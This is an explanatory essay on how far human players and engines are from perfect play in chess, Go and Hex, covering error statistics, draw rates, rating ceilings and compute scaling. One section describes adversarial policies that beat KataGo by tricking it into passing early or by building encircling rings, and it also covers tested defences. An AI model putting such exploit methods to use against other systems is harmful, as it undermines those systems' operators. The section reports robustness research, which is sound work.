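Recent world championship games contain very small errors by any of these measures. In 2021 a writer for Lichess ran every title game since 1886 through Stockfish 14. *Exact, Exacting*, by cynosureChess, reports that the third game of the 2021 match between Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi was the most accurate of all. Carlsen's average loss was 2 centipawns and Nepomniachtchi's was 3. Some games from the Victorian era had combined losses of more than 200.

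Ismail puts the best players' errors in title matches at about 0.4 points per game. Viswanathan Anand averaged 0.40 over 88 games, Carlsen 0.41 over 56 and Kasparov 0.52 over 197. The first official champion, William Steinitz, averaged 1.30. Carlsen's average is higher, at 0.66, in a larger sample that includes elite tournaments, perhaps because players there prepare less for each opponent and take more risks.

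Cmiel reports that, by Ismail's calculation, the two players in the 2024 match missed an average of 0.4 points over the first 12 games, making it the second most accurate match in championship history after Kasparov and Anand's in 1995. Four of those 12 games still had a winner. Commentators with engines harshly criticized the standard of play as low on social media. Lichess' *The World Championship Match in 5 Graphs* found hardly any difference between the players in the number of moves with an accuracy above 80.

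In the 2021 match, too, the evaluation stayed near zero in many games, according to ChessBase's *Statistics and numbers*. It jumped in Carlsen's favour when Nepomniachtchi blundered in games 8, 9 and 11. Those blunders decided who kept the title, but an average over the whole match would mostly reflect the quiet games.

The most accurate games also tend to be the easiest to play accurately. Most were short games in which the players followed deeply studied openings, traded pieces quickly and reached endgames where many moves kept the draw. The players may also have learned their moves from the same engine later used to score those moves. cynosureChess notes that an older version of Stockfish might have ranked the 2018 match highest if the players had prepared with that version.

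### Checking moves against the right answer

Tablebases remove doubt about whether moves are judged correctly, but they cover only positions with few pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, checked moves in positions with at most six pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the position's true result for the player. They excluded lost positions because no move can make those results worse.

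Their data came from two collections of games. About 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server provided 24.6 million usable decisions, and about a million international tournament games by strong players provided 880,000. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each side had three minutes.

Their simplest measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them throw away half a point or more, the blunder potential is 0.5. A player moving at random would then blunder half the time. Real players do much better, and the researchers describe how much better with a single number, c. They assume that the player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, the chance of a blunder is

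β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives these approximate blunder rates.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs in three-minute games | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Tournament players blunder much less than amateurs at every level of difficulty. But their blunder rate rises about eightfold between positions where half the available moves are blunders and positions where nine tenths are. The tournament players had far more time in most of their games, so skill alone does not explain the difference between the two columns.

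Anderson and colleagues found that small changes in difficulty outweighed large differences in rating. Among the amateurs, players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 when their positions had a blunder potential 0.2 lower. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3, even though the amateurs were playing blitz.

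The amateurs' blunder rate rose sharply in the last few seconds on the clock but was nearly flat when they had more than about ten seconds left. At the same blunder potential, stronger players gained proportionally more from extra time. Players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher.

Players blundered more often when they spent longer on a move, probably because they stop to think when a position is hard. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) found a similar pattern at slow time limits, using more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games between 2014 and 2017 by players rated 2500 or higher. Faster moves were better on average, but moves tended to be worse when players had less time left for the game, so a shortage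 of time can still be harmful.

Anderson and colleagues compared the three factors directly by having a program predict whether an amateur would blunder. They balanced the sample so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
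| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Once the program had the difficulty of the position, adding ratings and time did not measurably improve its predictions. In a related test, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. The program had an advantage because it used the tablebase to count how many of the available moves were mistakes.

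Despite this result, skill has a large effect on who wins. A player rated 1800 should score about 97% against one rated 1200, but on any one move the weaker player often faces an easy choice and gets it right. Difficulty varies greatly from move to move, and both players face some hard positions. The stronger player's lower error rate applies throughout the game. When the researchers compared players in exactly the same position, ratings predicted blunders better, with 62% accuracy.

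In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In each of these, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so the blunders don't look like deliberate risks. Experienced players may be following a rule of thumb that normally works but fails in these positions.

The study gives a firm error rate only for six-piece endings, which differ from the rest of the game. With more pieces on the board, a player has more to calculate and may not know which features of the position matter. The study also shows that even very strong players sometimes play a move that loses a win or a draw in positions where the correct answer is known for certain, so at least some of the errors that engines find in human play are real.

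### Where an engine's mark can mislead

Outside the tablebases, an engine may mark a sound move as an error. If two moves both keep the draw, the engine may rate one 30 centipawns higher, even though the result against perfect play is the same. The engine's evaluation can also change with search depth. cynosureChess used searches about 20 half-moves deep and warns that a move that looks bad at that depth may look good at 45.

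Ismail's figures for games between engines show that the engine he used to evaluate moves makes mistakes. Stockfish averaged −0.14 missed points per game in those games, which would be impossible if the evaluations were perfect, because no move can improve a position's true value. The figure can be negative when an engine plays better moves than the weaker engine evaluating it had found. Human players rarely find better moves than a modern engine, but a move it counts as a mistake may occasionally be a good one.

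Evaluations are also based on engine-strength replies, an assumption that the developers of the Leela odds bots dropped. So a move that an engine marks down by 20 centipawns may be a good choice against a grandmaster, while one with no centipawn loss may be a poor choice if the player has to follow it with ten accurate moves.

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Park (2026) tested whether positions that an engine rates as equal are also equal for people. Park selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated within 10 centipawns of zero. These positions occurred 16.1 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. Park then compared White's score in each position with the score that the players' ratings predicted.

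Some positions favoured White and others Black. The typical deviation was 1.8 percentage points, equivalent to about 12 rating points. To rule out chance, Park divided the accounts into two groups and compared positions from the same opening family. For each extra point of deviation in one group, the other group showed 0.69 points on average, and 0.94 in the most popular positions. The pattern also appeared in games from June 2026. Players on the disfavoured side took longer over their moves, which suggests their side was harder to play.

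Park can't say whether the positions caused the difference, because people choose their openings and those who choose a particular line may know it unusually well. The players were ordinary Lichess users rated 1000 and above, so the effect could be different among grandmasters. A deviation of two points is small, and it is a reason to doubt small centipawn losses but not large blunders.

Players who are ahead often give up part of their advantage on purpose. A grandmaster who is three pawns up may exchange queens and let the advantage shrink to two, because the simpler position is easier to win. An engine counts this as a loss of 100 centipawns. Shin similarly accepted small losses in Seoul to keep the position quiet. Under the tablebase definition, such a move loses nothing as long as the position is still won.

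Strittmatter and colleagues tried to separate human habits from the ordinary limits of calculation. They ran a weakened engine of about human strength on the same positions the players had faced, then used a much stronger engine to evaluate both sets of moves. When players were ahead, their moves tended to be worse if they departed from the weaker engine's choices. When they were behind, they departed more often, and their moves were better than the weaker engine's. Players who were ahead may have been simplifying deliberately, but overconfidence or relaxed attention could also explain their worse moves, and the stronger engine's evaluations don't show which explanation is right.

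Ismail's partial remedy is a score he calls Game Intelligence, which rises with the points a player wins and falls with the points the player misses. The average chess player has 100. In title matches, Carlsen comes first with 161 and Anand has 159, even though they missed almost the same number of points. Ismail takes this as a sign that Carlsen's moves provoke more mistakes from his opponents. In the larger sample, Fischer ties with Carlsen at 157 despite missing more points. This comparison is weaker because Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of their opponents, and Fischer's opponents may have been easier to beat.

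### How small errors decide games

Suppose a game starts as a draw, one player never makes a losing mistake, and the other has a fixed chance p of making one on each move. The second player avoids such a mistake for 40 moves with probability (1 − p)^40. If that player draws when they avoid one and loses otherwise, their expected score is half that probability, which can be converted to a rating gap.

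| Chance of a losing mistake per move | Games with no such mistake in 40 moves | Expected score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 48% | 14 |
| 1% | 67% | 33% | 120 |
| 3% | 30% | 15% | 304 |
| 5% | 13% | 6% | 465 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 851 |

A player who avoids losing mistakes on 95% of moves therefore loses 87% of the games. Most of that player's moves could match an engine's, and the average centipawn loss could still look good. For example, losing 10 centipawns on each of 57 moves and 500 on one other gives an average of about 18. A player who loses 20 on every move has a worse average but could still draw.

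Anderson and colleagues found that real errors are not spread so evenly. If half the games are so simple that the player never errs, and the other half carry a 2% risk of error on each move, the average risk is still 1%, but the player gets through 72% of games without an error instead of 67%. This is another reason quiet games produce more draws, and why an opponent can gain a lot by making the position difficult.

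In a title match, a single error can outweigh many good moves. In 2024 Ding and Gukesh were level going into the last game, which was heading for a draw and a tiebreak. According to FIDE (2024), Ding made a huge mistake on move 55 and resigned three moves later, losing the match 7.5–6.5. In game 5 of the 2026 match, Gukesh had almost equalised against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. ETV Bharat's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Gukesh then offered a queen exchange on move 31, with only a few minutes left, and reached a lost ending.

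When two people play, their mistakes often cancel out. In game 9 of the same match, Sindarov had a position that computer analysis showed as completely winning. DT Next's *World Chess Championship* (2026) describes how several unforced errors let Gukesh escape with a draw. Two players with the same error rate can have an even match, even if that rate is high. If an engine replaces one of them, the other faces an opponent that makes far fewer errors.

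Carlsen missed 0.41 points a game in title matches and made about 53 moves a game. If all of his errors had turned draws into losses, at half a point each, he would have made one on about 1.6% of his moves. By this rough estimate, his expected score against an opponent that never erred would be about 22%, which corresponds to a rating deficit of about 220 points.

Ratings and earlier matches suggest a deficit of 400 to 700 points. Carlsen would have to make a losing mistake on about 3 to 6% of his moves to produce a deficit that large over games of the same length, two to four times as often as in his title matches. Some of the points he missed in those matches were probably missed wins, which makes the difference even larger. The most likely explanation is that an engine gives its opponent harder positions than a human challenger does, so a player's error rate against people understates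 their error rate against the engine.

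## How far are the engines themselves from perfect play?

The points Shin gave back in Seoul were net of any points KataGo lost, as in every measurement of humans against engines. An engine's errors make its opponent's losses look smaller than they were, so the gap between humans and engines is only a lower bound on the gap between humans and perfect play.

An engine's remaining distance from perfect play is hard to measure because the moves must be graded by something stronger than the engine. Engines can grade grandmasters' moves, but only tablebases and exact solvers can grade engines' moves with certainty, and they cover only small or specially built positions. Another engine of similar strength may misjudge the same positions. When Romein and Bal solved Awari, a board game of the mancala family, the solution showed that the top two programs had found a correct move in only 82% and 87%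 of cases, although people had assumed they were almost perfect (Husna and Müller, *Analysing KataGo*, 2025).

### Draws between engines

Strong chess engines draw so often that organisers have to take steps to reduce draws. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) runs long matches between leading engines on powerful hardware. According to TCEC's guide to its openings, closely matched engines with plenty of time draw nearly 90% of their games from balanced positions. In a 100-game final with 95 draws, the champion might win three games and lose two, a margin that could easily be luck.

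TCEC therefore starts its top-level games from unbalanced openings. Traditional engines evaluate the normal starting position as 0.15 to 0.20 pawns better for White. In TCEC's Premier League, the favoured side usually starts 0.50 to 0.80 pawns ahead, and in the final it sometimes starts more than a full pawn ahead. Chessdom reports that for the 2025 final, the organiser had Stockfish and Leela analyse each candidate opening for seven to ten minutes on a very fast computer, and preferred positions where the two engines predicted different continuations. Stockfish won that final with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025).

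Correspondence players, who have days for each move and use engines, draw even more. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) describes a world championship final, played from November 2022 to August 2025, in which 126 of the 136 games were drawn. The other ten had a winner only because one player, the former world champion A.S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten opponents who received those wins had drawn all their other games and shared the title. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many correspondence tournaments and describes a test of a new scoring system to separate the players.

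If the 126 games were independent and each had the same chance of producing a winner, that chance was below 2.4% with 95% confidence. We would expect this if both sides almost never turned a drawn position into a lost one. But the opponents probably consult much the same engines. If those engines miss a winning attack, neither player finds it and the game still ends in a draw. A high draw rate therefore shows that players rarely make mistakes their opponents can punish, but they may make others that nobody notices.

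### Mistakes that game pairs reveal

When an engine plays the same opening once as White and once as Black, its combined score can prove that it made a mistake, even if nobody knows the opening's true result. Suppose perfect play from the opening gives White v points, where v is 1, 0.5 or 0. A perfect player would score at least v with White and at least 1 − v with Black, so at least one point in total. An engine that scores half a point or less must have made at least one mistake that changed a result, unless it lost on time.

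By this test, Leela made such mistakes in five of the first ten pairs of the 2025 final. Stockfish lost at least three pairs in the match, so the champion made them too. In 2026 Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive TCEC season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The score was 59–41, a lead of about 63 Elo points. Leela lost the six finals before that, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points in each (Blass 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). These results give no sign that the leading engines have become impossible to beat.

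New versions also keep beating old ones, which shows that the old ones made mistakes. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18. If the games had started from balanced openings, many would probably have been draws despite these mistakes.

### Why draws limit a perfect player's rating

If chess is a draw, a perfect player never loses but can win only when the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose the opponent draws a share d of the games and loses the rest. The opponent's expected score is d/2, and Elo's formula gives a rating gap of

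400 × log10((2 − d) / d)

| Share of games the weaker player draws | Weaker player's score | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 798 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 98% | 49% | 7 |

A perfect player can be rated at most 191 points above an opponent that draws half the games between them. Calculating further would not widen the lead, because the perfect player already knows the true result of every position. The opponent may still make many inferior moves that never change the result, so the small lead doesn't mean that it plays almost perfectly.

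In Go, a komi that includes half a point rules out ties, so even a small advantage on the board can decide the game. Go ratings can therefore keep rising long after chess ratings would have levelled off. Husna and Müller give ratings for two KataGo networks on the project's own scale, 7,098 for the small network and 13,489 for the large one. The gap of more than 6,000 rating points shows that the large network is vastly stronger, but it does not measure how many points of territory that network would lose by against a perfect player.

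### Estimates of the rating of perfect play in chess

Regan estimated the rating of perfect play at 3571 by extrapolating from players' average errors, and he supported the estimate with an argument about draws. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, that player would score 1%, which would put the opponent at most about 800 points higher. Nobody has tested whether a 2800-rated player could get those draws.

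His later estimates start from engines instead. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, Regan assumes that a slightly randomised version of a leading engine would score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy. TCEC rated Stockfish at 3226 at the time, so he put the ceiling at 3500 to 3600. He also writes that two or three draws in every twenty games would be enough, but that is a score of only 5 to 7.5%, which by Elo's formula would put the ceiling at about 3660 to 3740.

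The randomisation is needed because an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would reply could steer the game towards its mistakes. In the comments on the post, Peter Gerdes objects that a perfect player seeking the highest possible rating would choose, among the moves that keep the true result, those most likely to make the opponent go wrong. He thinks 3600 may be about right for the best possible engine, but that a perfect player with unlimited resources could be rated much higher. Regan replies that his assumption already covers every possible strategy, and that a program scoring over 90% against the randomised engine would refute it.

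In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if it is expected to score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines, slightly randomised and with two hours for a game, already meet this standard. If Stockfish 17 does, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it. He proposes a rating range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play.

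The same notes undermine the older method of extrapolating errors to zero. For games from the second half of 2024, a straight line through the errors put perfect play at only 3193, lower than the rating Regan had used for Stockfish seven years earlier. When he instead extrapolated the share of moves that match the engine's first choice to 100%, he got a rating above 5000. But leading engines agree with each other on only about 75% of moves at the depths he uses, so a perfect player need not match any of them every time. Regan attributes the problem to the engine checking the moves, which plays at about 3100 to 3200 and cannot reliably measure anything stronger.

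Other published estimates have less support. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues for a ceiling of about 4000 because chess is a draw and a strong enough player can always hold the draw. This argument supports a ceiling, but Friedel does not calculate the number. A reader replies that in about 2010, extrapolating draw rates to longer time limits and higher ratings gave a ceiling of 3800, and that 3700 now seems more accurate.

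These ratings depend on the scale. In 2017 the leading engines were rated about 200 points higher on the CCRL list than on TCEC's. The estimated distance from the best engine to perfect play is therefore more useful than the rating. If that distance is at most 200 points, and engines lead Carlsen by 400 to 700, then perfect play is at most 600 to 900 points above him. The 200-point limit depends on Regan's unproven assumption about scoring 25% against any opponent.

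### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller, at the University of Alberta, tested KataGo on Go endgames that a solver can work out exactly. They began with 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Most of the board is settled, and the remaining contests are small and don't affect one another, so the solver can analyse each contest separately and then work out the best order of play.

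To get more positions, they had the solver play out the winning moves in nine of these problems, using versions with clearer borders between the contests. The 126 positions along the way became new tests, which they called the "perfect games" set. They made another 371 positions from simplified versions of one problem. A KataGo move counted as correct if it kept the best possible result.

| Positions | Number | Strong network without search | Strong network with 100 visits |
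|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with clearer borders | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| "Perfect games" set | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The original problems often have only one or two winning moves. The problems in the two larger sets are easier, because they often have four to ten winning moves and because the contests run out as play goes on.

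KataGo then played matches against the solver, using 500 visits (roughly, playouts) per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of matches from the "perfect games" set and 100% of those from the simplified problem. The 90.8% is lower than KataGo's success rate on single moves, probably because one wrong move in the rest of the game is enough to lose.

More search did not reliably correct the mistakes. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first but fell again as the search increased towards 102,400 visits. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo eventually spent almost all its visits on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

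These results show that KataGo can lose a won game even when most of the board is settled. But the positions test the exact order of small endgame moves, where a single lost point can change the winner. The 90.8% is a success rate on these positions and can't be converted into a distance from perfect play over a whole game.

### An expert's estimate for the whole game

Morse's guess of one stone, or about 14 points, is the only figure here for a full game of Go, and it is an expert opinion. He told Lantz he was "pretty confident" about it. He would be surprised if a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses gained more than komi, about 7 or 8 points, though he is less sure of this.

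Morse bases the estimate on games KataGo plays against itself and other leading programs, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny advantage. He says that at Shin's level, a one-point mistake is almost severe, while errors of a tenth of a point are common. In one game between two copies of KataGo, Morse thought the losing side had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead, but its search records included the move. He thinks it chose the line as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

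If Shin needs about 18.5 points to play KataGo evenly and KataGo is another 7 to 14 points from perfection, Shin is roughly 25 to 33 points from perfect play. KataGo's lead over Shin would then be 57% to 73% of that distance.

Morse's evidence is limited because two copies of KataGo evaluate positions in the same way. If both misjudge a type of position, neither will exploit the mistake, and the game will look close and precise. Other leading Go programs learned by similar methods, so their games with KataGo don't remove this doubt. In his commentaries, Shin sometimes calls KataGo's recommendations errors.

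### An opponent that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that KataGo misjudges. They trained another program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its results improved.

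Their first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on the final count. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

The second adversary won in ordinary play. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically puts its own winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger to the ring only one move before it loses the whole ring.

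| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but not enough to be a practical defence. With 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

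The adversary beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo easily beats, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles should become rare as play gets stronger. This one ranges from amateur play to well above the best professionals, although finding it took a deliberate search.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. At 14 points for each additional stone, nine stones are worth about 116 to 119 points, so KataGo must have lost more than that many points in a single game.

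### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won only when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the other's latest version. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

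| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attacks used rings of various shapes. In the first, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently to capture one in return. A rule against repeating earlier positions prevented that capture, and a group that had looked dead survived.

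People easily handle the differences between the rings, but each new shape caused the program trouble again. The transformer's failure suggests that the usual type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge such rings.

The defences still had some effect. A program trained against a fixed attack soon learned to beat that attack, and finding new attacks took far more computing power than defending against known ones. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when the program used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

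In 2026 Morse told Lantz that the obvious attacks no longer work against KataGo, because its developers trained it on the positions it had misjudged. He also believes many other weaknesses exist, most harder for people to understand than the rings. Neither claim comes with a test, and Tseng and colleagues' measurements stop at the May 2024 network. Their experiments show why old attacks can fail while new ones still succeed. Morse said Shin used no attack of this kind in Seoul.

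### Far above humans on average

A rating or an average loss in points reflects each type of position in proportion to how often it comes up in play. Large rings of stones almost never come up in games between strong players, so KataGo can misjudge them badly and still beat every professional on even terms. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can create such a position in nearly every game, and then the average no longer predicts the result. Amateurs judge these positions better than KataGo does, so an engine can be far stronger than humans overall and still be weaker in some positions.

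Regan's upper limit for chess assumes that an engine scores at least 25% against any possible opponent, but strong results against ordinary opponents are not enough to justify that assumption. KataGo with 4,096 visits was well above the best humans, yet it scored less than 3% against the adversary. Chess engines may be less exposed, since Wang and colleagues leave open whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable, and the possibility of a draw may give a chess engine more protection.

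KataGo's distance from perfect play therefore depends on what the perfect player knows about KataGo. A perfect player who chose the moves with the best guaranteed margin might beat it by only a few points, as Morse expects. One who also knew its weaknesses could lead it into a position it evaluates wrongly and win by more than a hundred points.

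## Does the engines' lead come from more search or from better judgement?

KataGo lost most of its games to the adversary even with 10 million visits per move, so a large search could not make up for a wrong evaluation of the rings. In ordinary positions, search and evaluation both add to an engine's strength, and the balance between them affects how much further engines can improve. The computation needed for search grows exponentially with depth. If the engines' lead came only from looking deeper, each further gain would multiply the computation needed, and progress would soon become impractical. But a better evaluation can make an engine stronger without extra search.

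### The cost of depth

Programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. According to *Research Re* (2024), a program that examined every continuation at a million positions a second could look only 5 or 6 plies ahead at tournament speed, because a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves.

Chess engines avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta. Suppose the program has already found a move worth +1 and is examining a second one. If the first reply it considers leaves the program at −3, the second move can't be worth more than −3, so the program skips the other replies. At best, this reduces the number of positions searched to about its square root without changing the chosen move. Even so, a computer must be about five times as fast to search one ply deeper in the same time, according to *a short history of computer chess*, so searching ten plies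 deeper would take nearly ten million times the speed.

### What a doubling of computing adds

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against one another, each searching to a different depth. The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper takes 5.5 times the work, each extra ply should then add about 250 points. Thompson found that this held for versions searching four to six plies, but that deeper versions gained less than predicted.

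A later rule of thumb gives 50 to 70 points per doubling of speed. *Elo versus speed*, a forum discussion, traces it to a 1991 book by Newborn and David Levy. The gain depends on how much computing the engine already has. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) reproduces measurements from the Stockfish project. Making the program 16% faster added 32 points when each side had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second a move. With six times as much time, the same speed-up added 21 points. At those rates, a doubling would add about 150 points in the faster games and 97 in the slower ones.

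*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the decline over a much wider range. Braun trained a small network by having it play itself, then rated it with different amounts of search in matches against Stockfish 13. Each rating below comes from the 100-game match with the score closest to 50%.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
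| None, policy network only | 1658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 41 |

The last two gains have wide margins of error, since each rating is uncertain by about 50 points. At the two largest budgets, the program also ran several searches at once, which makes each one a little less useful. The decline is still visible despite both problems.

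Some of the decline comes from draws. In Braun's matches, the network drew 24 of 100 games without search and 56 of 100 with the largest search, although the scores were close to even in both. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the gain per doubling falls much less if draws are excluded. So a doubling may still improve an engine's moves by nearly as much as before while adding fewer rating points.

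The rating gain from a doubling can also reach zero. In *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 discussion, Laskos guessed that this would happen to Komodo at about 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL scale, where it would draw every game against itself. He was thinking of games from the standard opening position. Engines near that level still win and lose many games from TCEC's unbalanced openings.

An engine's evaluation also affects how much it gains from more search. Hans Berliner compared his chess machine HiTech with LoTech, the same machine without most of its chess knowledge, and found that extra speed strengthened them at very different rates. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly notes that DeepMind's neural engines gained more from extra thinking time than conventional engines.

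### From doublings to results

The gain per doubling determines how a player's results improve with computing. If each doubling adds k points, then C times as much computing adds k × log2(C) points. By Elo's formula, a lead of d points makes the stronger side's expected score 10^(d/400) times the weaker side's. Combining the two gives

score ratio = 10^(k × log2(C) / 400) = C^(k/120)

because 400 divided by log2(10) is about 120. If there are no draws, this ratio is also the odds of winning, in the betting sense.

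The rating grows with the logarithm of computing, while the score ratio grows as a power of it, which is the square root when k is 60. Ten doublings then multiply computing by 1,024 and add 600 points, which gives a score ratio of about 32 to 1. The same formula gives how much extra computing a lead would require if it came from search alone.

| Points per doubling | Gain from ten doublings | Score ratio after ten doublings | Computing for a 400-point lead | Computing for a 700-point lead |
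|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 10,000 times | 11 million times |
| 60 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 100 times | 3,300 times |
| 120 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 10 times | 57 times |

Engines lead the best humans by roughly 400 to 700 points. At 60 points per doubling, an engine that started level with the world champion could gain that lead with 100 to 3,300 times as much computing, which is well within what decades of faster hardware can provide. At 30 points per doubling, a 700-point lead would take 11 million times as much. Both rates are measured in engine-list points, which are probably worth less than points on the human scale, so the computing needed would be higher.

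The formula fails over long ranges because k falls. If the first doubling adds 60 points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, ten doublings add 391 points instead of 600, and the score ratio is 9.5 to 1. Even unlimited doublings would add only 600 points. In a real case, Braun's network gained 469 points when it went from 100 to 1,000 searches. Two more tenfold increases at that rate would have brought the total gain to 1,407 points, a score ratio of about 3,300 to 1. The actual total was 795 points, a ratio of about 97 to 1.

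### Replacing search with training

An engine's developers can also use more computing before any game begins, by training the network for longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. He chose Hex because its difficulty is easy to vary by changing the size of the board, and because it is easy to program for fast play on graphics cards. A program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9 already existed, so he could also measure how far each network was from perfect play.

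Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. As in AlphaZero, each network learned by playing against itself with the help of search. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 rating points. That is 150 points per doubling, or a score of about 70% against an opponent with half as much training. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three, which would be 120 points.

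Jones compares it to a toy game in which each player draws one random number for each unit of computing they have, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computing wins two thirds of the time. In the formula above, this corresponds to a k of 120, where the score ratio equals the ratio of computing. He regards the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds the same behaviour in other games.

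*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar steady rise in Connect Four and Pentago, two smaller board games, up to optimal play. It also estimates from Jones's data that the score ratio grows in proportion to computing raised to the power 1.3, close to the 1.25 implied by 150 points per doubling. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes these results as power laws in playing strength. The rise in Hex stops at perfect play because further training can't improve on it.

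Jones then varied the search that each trained network used during play, from 1 to 512 nodes. On the 9-by-9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength. This surprised Jones, who had expected extra search to take much less compute than extra training for the same improvement. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that may arise.

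### AlphaGo Zero without search

The most direct test of a network's judgement is to let it play without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) compares DeepMind's published ratings. Without search, AlphaGo was rated about 2,200 and AlphaGo Zero's network 3,055. With search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 5,185.

On roughly the same scale, Fan Hui, the European champion, had 2,908 points and the best professionals had about 3,600. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was therefore a little above Fan Hui and about 550 points below the best professionals.

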